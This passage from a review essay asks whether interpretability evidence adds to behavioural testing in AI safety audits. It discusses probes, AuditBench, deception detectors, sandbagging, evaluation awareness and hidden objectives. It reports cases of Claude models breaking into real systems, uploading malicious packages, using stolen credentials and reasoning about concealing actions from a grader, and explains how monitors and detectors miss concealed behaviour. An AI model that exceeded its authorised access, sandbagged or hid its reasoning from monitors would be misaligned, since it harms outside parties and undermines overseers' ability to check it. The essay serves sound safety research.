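A more complex method might find information that these monitors missed. Sparse autoencoders are a natural candidate because they split activations into features that people can often interpret. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes that read these features with five standard methods that read the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B directly. The comparison used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page.

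The researchers imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of methods. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data, and the researchers score that choice on new data. They then add the sparse autoencoder probe to the quiver and repeat the process. If the probe adds value, the average score should rise.

The practitioner picked the sparse autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Sparse autoencoders also did not help when training examples were scarce or unbalanced. The researchers found no benefit with mislabelled examples, where they compared one sparse autoencoder probe directly with a standard one. On unfamiliar data, the sparse autoencoder probes often did worse, although the researchers had expected them to do better. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99,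 but scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French.

A weak baseline again made sparse autoencoder probes look better than they were. Their share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6% when they could use every word of a prompt instead of only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave the standard probes a good way to use every word too, and the share fell to 8.7%.

Readable features led the researchers to labelling errors in a well-known grammar dataset. A feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical text did not match many of the dataset's labels, and those labels often turned out to be wrong. A standard probe could also find such errors, but the single feature did considerably better on the mislabelled sentences.

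These results are a good reason to try a simple probe first when the property is known and labelled examples exist. They are weaker evidence about searches for an unknown property, because nobody has the labels needed to train a probe for it. Kantamneni and colleagues present their study as only one piece of evidence about sparse autoencoders. The study also compares internal methods only with each other, so even a clear win for one method would not have shown that internal methods add anything to behavioural tests.

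### Facts that the transcript already settles

Sometimes a proof can show in advance that internal evidence adds nothing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives such a proof for a monitor that already has the transcript of a conversation with a language model. If the transcript settles a fact, such as whether the user asked about trademarks, an ideal monitor can learn nothing more about that fact from a description of the model's activations. But a real monitor might overlook something in a long transcript that a good description would make obvious.

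Denamganaï tested this with natural language autoencoders, which are trained to describe a model's activations in English. A language model judge had to pick the true account of a conversation from among eight false ones. On a scale where 0% means the evidence did not help and 100% is a perfect ranking, the judge scored between 92% and 100% when it read the transcript. When it read the description of the activations instead, it scored 12% for one model and about 25% for the other.

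The proof does not cover facts about how the model reached its answer. In another experiment, Denamganaï put hints into multiple-choice questions and asked whether a hint had caused the model's answer. A model that follows the hint and one that knows the answer anyway can produce the same transcript. A linear probe could detect the hint's effect in the activations, although the English descriptions never mentioned the hint.

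Internal evidence could add the most for this kind of fact. But the correct labels in the experiment came from running the model again without the hint, which is a test of behaviour. The probe added information that a single transcript lacked, but a second run could also have supplied it. The probe would be most useful in deployment, where a monitor may have no time for a second run or may not know which part of the prompt to remove.

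### When two models leave the same record

Some properties might remain undetected no matter how many more behavioural tests are run. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides its objective throughout testing can produce the same results as a model that never had one. They accept behavioural evidence as sufficient to show limits on bias, robustness to specified inputs and the presence of a capability, but consider internal evidence necessary to show the absence of hidden objectives or deception.

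*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument formally for models that can recognise a test. It also describes a version of Llama-3 built to follow a different policy outside evaluation. Standard tests of its outputs could not distinguish this version from an aligned model.

The logic is sound, but it shows only that two models can leave the same record, not how likely they are to do so. If a model with a hidden objective would be certain to pass every test, a clean record should not change a reviewer's mind, however many tests of the same kind are run. If such a model would slip up somewhere in the tests 40% of the time, a clean record should raise a reviewer's confidence that there is no hidden objective from 90% to about 94%. Behavioural tests can therefore give some support to a claim that a property is absent, provided there is a reason to think that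 the model would fail to hide it.

### DeepMind's case and the problem of inability

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro can be read as an attempt to give that reason. It used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness to argue that the model was incapable of causing severe harm by scheming.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that a model could fail such tests deliberately (sandbagging). The results can be trusted only if the model is not sandbagging, but a model aware enough to recognise the tests might have a motive to fail them. The case is therefore partly circular. DeepMind had acknowledged sandbagging as a limitation, but the reviewers found no argument for ruling it out.

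The reviewers also object that the tests measured action, not awareness. In most of the awareness tests, the model could finish its task only if it noticed that it had to change a configuration file. A model that left the file alone might not have understood its situation, or it might have understood and chosen not to act. They note that DeepMind did not examine the model's internal states or use techniques designed to bring out hidden abilities.

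Nine of the eleven awareness tests followed this pattern, so the reviewers counted roughly three distinct tests. Duplication is therefore also a problem for behavioural evidence. A tenth test of whether a model will edit a configuration file may add as little as a probe that confirms what the first nine tests showed.

Internal evidence would have answered only some of the criticisms. The reviewers also complained that DeepMind had not defined severe harm or the system it was assessing. They drew up their own model of the deployed system, with eleven components including memory, tools, safety monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind's tests covered only the language model, and a probe of Gemini's activations would have done the same. If the system's memory supplied facts about its situation that the model lacked during testing, neither the tests nor the probe would have revealed this.

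The required level of confidence is another obstacle. According to the review, safety engineers typically aim for failure probabilities of around one in a billion where severe harm is possible, and no known method can demonstrate a rate that low by testing outputs alone. Checking a probe on a few thousand examples would not come close either.

### Detectors that have never met a real case

Internal evidence can in principle distinguish two models that behave identically in tests, because a model with a hidden objective must differ internally from one without. But the difference may not appear in the activations during a test. A model with a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase might process every other prompt almost exactly as a clean model would. Even if a difference does appear, the method used has to be able to detect it.

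A detector gives the same clean reading when it misses a hidden objective as when there is none. Seth and Sankarapu's argument therefore applies to internal evidence too, unless someone knows how often the detector would catch a real case. Developers usually measure this on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave, because they have no confirmed real cases.

Suppose a detector never gives a false alarm and catches 95% of these planted objectives. If it worked equally well on real ones, a reviewer who was 90% confident that the model had no hidden objective would become 99.4% confident after the detector found nothing.

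Now suppose she thinks there is only an even chance that real hidden objectives resemble the planted ones, and that otherwise the detector would catch just 10% of them. The overall chance of catching a real one is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.525.

A clean reading then raises her confidence only to 95%. Testing the detector on another thousand planted objectives would measure the 95% figure more precisely, but most of her doubt is about whether real objectives resemble planted ones, and the extra tests would do little to settle that.

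Seth and Sankarapu call a version of this worry the strongest objection to their proposal. They describe a claim as "fragile assurance" if independent reviewers cannot reproduce it or if it goes further than the structure of its evidence allows. They accept that internal evidence could produce a new form of fragile assurance, and they respond by requiring several kinds of internal evidence to agree.

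Agreement between methods helps if they fail for different reasons. If three detectors each miss 10% of real cases independently, all three miss only one case in a thousand. But if their developers tuned them on the same planted objectives, all three could miss an unfamiliar one. Seth and Sankarapu say that if reproducible internal evidence turns out to be unattainable, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support. That seems better than accepting a weak detector because behavioural tests are weak too. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current internal methods work well enough on the failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

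If researchers find a hidden objective and confirm through interventions that it affects the model's behaviour, the claim that the model has no hidden objectives is false, even if the detector would miss many others. A detector of unknown reliability can therefore be worth running even when a negative result would be only weak evidence for that claim.

### When to expect added weight

Internal evidence will mostly duplicate tests when a failure shows in the system's outputs and the tests cover the operating conditions well. The manufacturer would probably do better to spend the money on encounters at dusk than on probing the warehouse network on more daylight recordings.

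Internal findings add more when the tests cannot separate two explanations of good behaviour. Suppose everyone in the staged encounters wore a yellow safety vest and the vehicle stopped every time. Its network could be responding to people or to vests. If editing the network's representation of yellow prevents the vehicle from braking, the manufacturer learns that braking depends on that representation, which ten thousand successful stops did not reveal. It can then run encounters with people in ordinary clothes. The internal finding may add little once those results are in, but without it nobody might have thought to run those tests.

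Internal signals may also help when a system's outputs are too sparse or arrive too late. VAD's planned route described the next three seconds in detail, which gave the visible monitor a lot of information. If the warehouse network outputs only a speed, two moments at the same speed could look identical from outside even though the network represents a worker ahead in only one of them. The driving audit found that probes had no advantage for failures that depended on hidden surroundings, so the manufacturer should test whether a probe helps here. It should first build the best monitor it can from the vehicle's speed, load, braking history and light sensor, then add the probe's reading and count how many more failures the combined monitor catches on new shifts with the same number of false alarms.

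Internal evidence could add the most when a model is deliberately concealing something, but that is also when its reliability is hardest to measure. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if internal methods proved no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. Researchers have begun to make that comparison on models with planted objectives.

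## What have audits of frontier models established with internal evidence?

Researchers can test auditors by hiding something in a model and seeing whether they find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with four human teams. They gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, then trained the model to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

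The game shows that auditors can uncover a concealed objective, but not how much interpretability helped. The winning teams had different access to the model from the losing one, and the teams also differed in their members and preferred methods. At least one technique from the game doesn't use activations. It makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal what the model learned in training. A fair test would compare auditors who differ only in whether they can see the activations, and would repeat the comparison many times, though people can't play again once they know the answer.

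### An automated auditor with and without internal tools

AuditBench replaces the human teams with a language model. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the copies not to confess to it, at two strengths, which made 56 models. The auditor, a small 2025 model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

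The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They use a second model to write many varied prompts and then show the auditor all the answers, and none of them reads activations.

The five internal tools were two forms of steering, a sparse autoencoder, a logit lens (which converts intermediate activations into likely next words), and activation oracles (models trained to describe activations in English). Their average effect depended on how the researchers made the target model.

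| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average effect of internal tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Weaker | +6.7 percentage points |
| From example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point either way |
| From documents describing it | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| From example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

These averages include one clearly harmful tool, steering models towards honesty. It cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models' outputs included false admissions of faults, which misled the auditor. Activation oracles and the other form of steering did best, each beating ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. That is weak evidence of a general benefit, because if each comparison were a coin flip, a tool would win at least 8 of 14 about 40% of the time.

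Internal tools helped in some cases. One model criticised proposed laws on AI but not other regulation. The auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two text-based tools, so an auditor who had either of those would have gained little from looking inside this model.

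In other cases the tools produced a useful clue, but the auditor missed it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the known tests. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap". A stronger auditor might narrow it, so the study is better evidence about what the auditor, Haiku 4.5, could do with these tools than about what the activations contained.

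The hardest models to audit were those that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On these, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves, because the narrow training used to plant them leaves a small, readable trace. Nobody knows which of the 56 models, if any, resembles a frontier model with a real hidden objective.

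### Probes for deception and sabotage

An audit can also use a probe already trained to recognise dishonesty. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested such probes in 2025 and reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. These figures do not give the number of false alarms, which depends on the threshold for flagging a response as dishonest.

In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues extended the approach to agents that write code and use tools. To identify lies, they looked for "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model makes while believing them false. They took a model to believe a claim if the conversation contained clear evidence for it, if the model stated it once researchers removed an incentive to lie, or if the model had needed to learn it to do well in training.

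The researchers trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts and tested them on agents in simulated workplaces. Some agents had only an ordinary task, while others were also instructed to complete a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supplied both possible answers. The suspicion score was the difference between the probe's readings for "Yes" and "No".

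| Test environment | Best probe (AUROC) | Best monitor reading only the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The probes also took far less compute to run than the language models that served as text monitors. That makes them attractive as runtime alarms, even though they are only slightly more accurate.

The probes had one advantage over the text monitors. An agent with a side task had the instruction for it in its context, so its activations could reflect that instruction at later steps, whereas the text monitors saw neither the agent's system prompt nor its reasoning. A probe that detected only the instruction would have done worse, because it would also have flagged steps before the sabotage began, which the researchers counted as innocent. But the instruction may still have helped the probes, and an agent that turned to sabotage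 on its own would have no such instruction.

Another experiment gives stronger evidence that internal findings can add information that transcripts lack. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both denied having the same goal. One had learned that goal in training and was lying, while the other was telling the truth. With the reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not tell which model was lying. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set beforehand, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

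This resembles the case where two models leave the same record and differ only in their internals. The probe may have detected the trained goal rather than the lie, but an auditor would want to know about either. However, a threshold that flags 3% of honest denials would produce about 30 false alarms in 1,000 answers from an honest model. An earlier study by Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective in the same setting, so the result depends on the probe and its training data.

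Nearly all the deception in this research comes from instructions, pressure or training. Hollinsworth and colleagues explain that they had to elicit deception because models rarely deceive spontaneously. About 76% of their training examples are existing conversations with a follow-up question and an honest or dishonest reply added. Most of the rest come from games of deception, orders to lie, or conversations in which the assistant had already behaved badly. They describe the dataset as largely artificial. Probes trained on these examples also performed well on long coding tasks, which is a real test of generalisation, but researchers had asked for the sabotage in those tasks too.

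### Does the model take its situation to be a test?

For an auditor, the most important fact a model can represent about its surroundings is whether it is being tested, because it may behave better than usual if it recognises a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

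Counts like this usually come from the model's written reasoning. If this one does, it shows that the model very often raised the possibility of being tested, but not that any particular activations represent that possibility or that the suspicion changed what the model did. It also doesn't show whether the model can tell tests from real work, since a model could suspect a test in 96% of tests and in 95% of ordinary tasks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) therefore examines both a model's propensity to distinguish evaluation from deployment and its ability to do so. It uses simulated scenarios in which the model works as a research assistant in an AI laboratory and could sabotage safety research.

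Even so, a rate of 96% greatly weakens behavioural evidence. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 1,000 tests but states in 960 of them that it suspects a test. Only 40 results are free of stated suspicion. If those 40 trials are independent, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 7%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 counted. The 40 may also be unusual cases, or the model may have suspected a test without writing it down.

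The same trend appears in other models and at other developers. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. The article lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and auditing agents as methods for checking a model's behaviour, but does not list reading activations. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, seemed more aware of evaluation than Claude Opus 4.6. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude more broadly that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected.

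Activations could reveal suspicion that a model does not write down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview contains a related finding, which the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST) recounts in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. During one training episode, the model reasoned internally about keeping its actions from a grader but wrote none of this in its scratchpad. Evidence of such unwritten reasoning has to come from activations. This is one episode, and IST notes that almost all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model.

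A probe for "being tested" would need the same checks that revealed format sensitivity in the probes Devbunova studied. It would also need a precise label, because "being tested" can refer to two different states. A model may represent its surroundings as simulated and its actions as therefore harmless, which could make it reckless. Or it may represent someone as judging its conduct, which could make it more careful.

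### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

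In July, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic based this on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly called the internet simulated. The September assessment withdraws the claim and concludes that Anthropic should not have inferred so much about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. It then compares several kinds of evidence. The table shows the main results for Mythos 5.

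| What Anthropic examined | Type of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How the model described its surroundings after each action | Written reasoning | Simulated in 72% of cases, real in 1%, no view in 27% |
| How separate copies judged the same outputs, one at a time | Written answers | 79% were evidence of a real system |
| Whether activations resembled those before words such as "perhaps" while the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated | Activations | 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in a matched control |
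| English descriptions of activations at 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation | Activations | 44 (19%) indicated that the surroundings were real |
| Replays with added signs of a real system, just before the model committed to the upload | Written reasoning and behaviour | The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but acted against it in about 45% either way |
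| Replays with an unambiguous statement that the system was real | Behaviour | The model never made the planned upload |

The written answers in the second row show that Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system, but during the exercise it explained them away. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, though the replays suggest that this was not the only problem. Adding signs of a real system changed what the model wrote about its surroundings but not how often it acted. The replays resemble interventions that test whether a model uses a representation, except that the researchers edited the text instead of the activations. Unless the model was certain, its stated view of its surroundings seems to have had little influence on what it did.

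Both results from activations suggest unspoken doubt. Anthropic regards them as inconclusive on their own and "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That seems about right, because the English descriptions come from natural language autoencoders, which can invent details and did little to help Denamganaï's judge identify what a conversation had been about. The transcript was also full of output from real websites, so a description that mentions a real payment page may just reflect the page. To show that the model privately believed the internet was real, researchers would have to change its representation of the internet as real and see whether it acted differently.

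Signs of rationalisation are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 about the harm it might be doing and examined the activations behind 2,430 answers that called its actions harmless. For 103 of these answers (4%), descriptions of the activations repeatedly included phrases like "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the descriptions may only summarise the text.

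Anthropic added a comparison for an internal research model that had also broken into an outside system. The model said in 225 answers that it would not proceed against a real target, but it continued its task in 210 of them. The descriptions indicated rationalisation in 10 of those 210, and never reliably in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. The comparison is a good idea, but it needs enough answers where the model stopped. If there were only 15, the same underlying rate would produce no indications of rationalisation about half the time.

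Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly recognised that its target was a real company, and said so in 89% of its answers to later questions, but it attacked anyway because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, further proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The model was right about the state of the world, but did harm because it was wrong about what it was allowed to do. This evidence comes from written answers and behaviour, not activations.

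Anthropic gives most weight to a model's written reasoning and answers to questions because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a fair reason for caution about newer tools, but the July mistake came from trusting the more familiar kind of evidence. The most persuasive results in the assessment come from comparing conditions, such as the same output in and out of context or the same decision with and without a warning.

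### Better training or better recognition of tests?

Newer models did better when Anthropic recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The results are therefore little evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

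Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines an AISI test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI published its own investigation at the same time. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they had noticed that they were being evaluated.

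Both explanations predict good results on more tests of the same kind, so such tests can't settle this, but an intervention might. Researchers could suppress a newer model's representation of being evaluated and run the exercise again. If harmful actions became much more common, the good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test. If nothing changed, the training explanation would gain support, provided that the edit also changed the model's answer to whether it was being evaluated. Researchers would have to treat separately the model's belief that its surroundings are simulated, because in Anthropic's simulations that belief accompanied harmful actions. Suppressing it by accident could make the model safer and hide any increase in harmful actions from suppressing the other representation.

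### How risk reports use internal evidence

Anthropic's risk reports combine many sources of evidence, as Bowman and colleagues did in the 2025 pilot. *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses whether Mythos Preview might use its access inside an organisation to cause serious harm later, for example by tampering with safety research. It estimates separately how likely the model is to try and how likely an attempt is to succeed. The first estimate draws on an alignment audit, trial use inside the company, monitoring of the training data, experience with earlier models, and tests of whether the model could act covertly. The report concludes that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models".

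This argument relies little on activations. Anthropic reasons that if earlier models had been pursuing dangerous goals, they would have made mistakes and left warning signs during heavy use. It acknowledges that a model could be so cautious that it never does anything noticeable, but considers this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6 because they were not good enough at covert behaviour. It takes further reassurance from the "limited" white-box investigation of recent models' internals.

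This uses the internal evidence where it is needed, because behavioural evidence cannot rule out a model that never shows its aims. But the conclusion would change little without the internal evidence. Outside reviewers had criticised DeepMind for not examining Gemini's internal states at all. Anthropic examined its models' internals and treated the result as a modest supplement, which fits the strength of the available methods.

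Later events weakened some of the other evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during an exercise in January. The model showed no sign of a hidden goal and tried several times to abandon the task, so the incident does not contradict the April conclusion about dangerous goals. But it shows that serious misconduct could go unnoticed for seven months. Anthropic also acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5.

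Written reasoning also proved unreliable as a basis for monitoring. Anthropic used the Mythos 5 incident to test part of the monitoring system from its August 2026 risk report. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning, and about half when it had only the instructions, actions and results. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the outside commentator thezvi, says that one problem covered in the August report is that training had exposed the models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Such pressure can reward reasoning for how it looks, which makes the reasoning worse evidence of how the model reached its decision.

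These weaknesses make internal evidence more desirable but no more reliable. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. Using a few reassuring readings of activations to replace lost behavioural evidence in a risk report would run that risk. Anthropic also arranged for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the 2026 incidents independently, with access to transcripts and employees.

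### Claims that an audit could make now

The table applies to audits of current frontier models with the methods described above. "In part" means the evidence raises confidence but does not rule out a serious alternative explanation.

| Claim | Does the evidence support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| This model has a particular hidden behaviour. | Yes, if auditors find it and then reproduce it | In AuditBench, internal tools sometimes supplied the lead and ordinary prompts confirmed it. |
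| A probe can detect sabotage that researchers have instructed a model to commit. | Yes, in the environments tested | Hollinsworth and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.980 and 0.987. |
| A probe can reveal a lie that the text does not give away. | Yes for planted goals, unknown for others | The probe separated true from false denials by two models, but an earlier study with other probes had failed. |
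| A probe will catch a model that turns to sabotage unprompted. | In part | Performance carried over from artificial examples to long tasks, but there are no confirmed natural cases to test it on. |
| Internal tools make audits more successful. | In part | They helped with the easiest AuditBench models and did harm on average with harder ones. The best text-based tools did better. |
| The model suspects that it is being tested. | Yes when it writes this, in part from activations alone | AISI reported a rate of 96% for one model. A probe may respond to the format of a test. |
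| Mythos 5 privately took the internet to be real. | In part, and weakly | Two readings of activations point that way, but both have innocent explanations. |
| The model behaves well because of its training and not because it recognises tests. | No | Anthropic and AISI disagree about this for newer Claude models, and good test results fit both explanations. |
| The model has no hidden objective. | No | Nobody knows how often current methods would find a real one. |

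## What standard should the evidence meet, and who could check it?

The researchers who audited frontier models chose their own tests, thresholds and comparisons, so their results are hard to compare. An outsider also can't tell whether they picked a threshold because it made a probe look good. Several proposals from 2026 would give developers and reviewers a common standard. Some would set numerical thresholds that results must meet, and others would change how researchers check one another's work.

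### A pilot with fixed minimum scores

Seth and Sankarapu specify their pilot closely enough for two laboratories to run it independently. The developer first states what the model reliably does and in what context. An outside verifier must be able to determine whether this claim is true, using test data the verifier controls. Their example is the claim that a model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. A bare assertion that a model is aligned would not qualify.

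The developer then supplies three kinds of internal evidence alongside ordinary refusal statistics. The verifier, or another independent body, sets the minimum results in advance. The two sides can agree to raise these minimums but not lower them.

| Evidence | What it should show | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The activations reveal whether a prompt asks for the forbidden help | AUROC of 0.95 on unseen cases that involve concealment |
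| Patching or ablation | Refusals depend on particular components | Removing them lowers the refusal rate by 1.5 standard deviations |
| Comparison before and after safety training | The probe's direction or the components emerged during safety training | Any positive difference |

The verifier repeats the work in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that keeps the model's weights and training data hidden. It runs the developer's published code and logs any deviation. A fixed computing budget, such as one day on an H100 chip, stops the verifier from searching until something fails. The verifier then publishes whether it reproduced the evidence fully, partly or not at all.

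Seth and Sankarapu consider it feasible now to run probes and smaller patching experiments in a sealed environment on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching of models with 405 billion or more parameters is not yet practical in such an environment. Comparing a model with its version from before safety training also requires weights that developers may not want to share with anyone.

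Two of the minimums are easy to meet. Suppose a model refuses 99% of forbidden requests, and this rate varies between test runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. Components whose removal lowers the rate to 98.4% would pass, even though the model refuses almost as often without them. The pilot also doesn't require a comparison with random ablations, the check that exposed the exaggerated effects in amnesic probing.

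If safety training had changed nothing, random variation would still produce a positive difference, and so meet the third minimum, about half the time. A well-behaved model could also fail to meet it, because the model may have learned to recognise weapons requests before safety training, which then only had to connect that recognition to a refusal.

A bigger limitation is that the pilot excludes the claims that motivated it, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. Nobody can currently settle that claim with a set of test cases, so it fails the pilot's first requirement. The claim about weapons requests meets the requirement, but ordinary tests already address much of it. The pilot would still show whether outsiders can reproduce internal evidence at all, which is worth knowing before anyone relies on such evidence for harder claims.

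### Why an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

The minimum for the probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probes. According to Seth and Sankarapu, those probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. Suppose a developer runs a detector at the lower end of this range on a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive. It flags 95 of the 100, but also 1% of the 999,900 honest responses, which is 9,999. The share of alarms that are right is

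95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0094,

or less than 1%.

An AUROC of 0.95 is a lower standard than this. If the scores for honest and deceptive responses follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only half of the deceptive responses when it flags 1% of the honest ones. To catch 95% of the deceptive responses while still flagging 1% of the honest ones, it would need an AUROC of about 0.9975. The table shows how often each detector's flags would be correct.

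| Share of responses that are deceptive | Detector that catches 95% | Detector that catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 49.0% | 33.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 0.50% |

Both detectors look excellent, and almost equally good, on a test set in which half the responses are deceptive. If only 100 responses in a million are deceptive, the better detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,500 for half of its alarms to be right.

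A detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. An alarm from the better detector raises the chance that a response is deceptive from 1 in 10,000 to almost 1 in 100. Someone who reads all 10,094 flagged responses, about 1% of the total, will see 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. The alarms are therefore a good way to direct human reviewers, but a poor reason to shut a model down automatically. A standard should require the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold the developer will actually use, and an estimate of how common bad cases are.

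### How many trials a claim needs

A verifier can also test the claim directly and count failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

For 300 trials without a failure, this gives the same 1% limit as in the warehouse. One failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A developer would likewise need about 30,000 honest responses without a false alarm to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is that low.

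Whether a 1% failure rate is low enough depends on who encounters the failures. A person who wants help with a weapon can keep rewording the request. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The limit also holds only for cases like those in the sample. Testing 300 plainly worded requests provides little evidence about requests hidden in a story or written in another language. If the verifier produced the 300 by rewording 30 originals, they may provide hardly more evidence than 30 trials, for which the limit is 9.5%.

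### Scientific criteria for an explanation

A finding can meet numerical standards and still have the wrong explanation. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A falsifiable claim is one that some test could prove wrong. A predictive claim specifies what the model will do in cases nobody has examined.

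They give the example of a translation model that has to choose a gender for "the doctor" in Spanish. One neuron makes it choose the masculine form. In the available data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to the profession, which would be a bias, or to text stating that the person is male, which would not. Repeating the experiment on the same data can't show which explanation is right, because both fit equally well. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need a new kind of case, such as a man who is not a doctor.

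Lee, Liu and colleagues grade four families of methods against the three criteria. The second family, concept bottleneck models, consists of networks trained to base their outputs on concepts chosen by experts.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
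| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family clearly meets all three criteria. The grades are broad judgements, so a reviewer would do better to apply the criteria to individual experiments. For example, Sion's paired puzzles tested a claim about a probe, and the claim failed.

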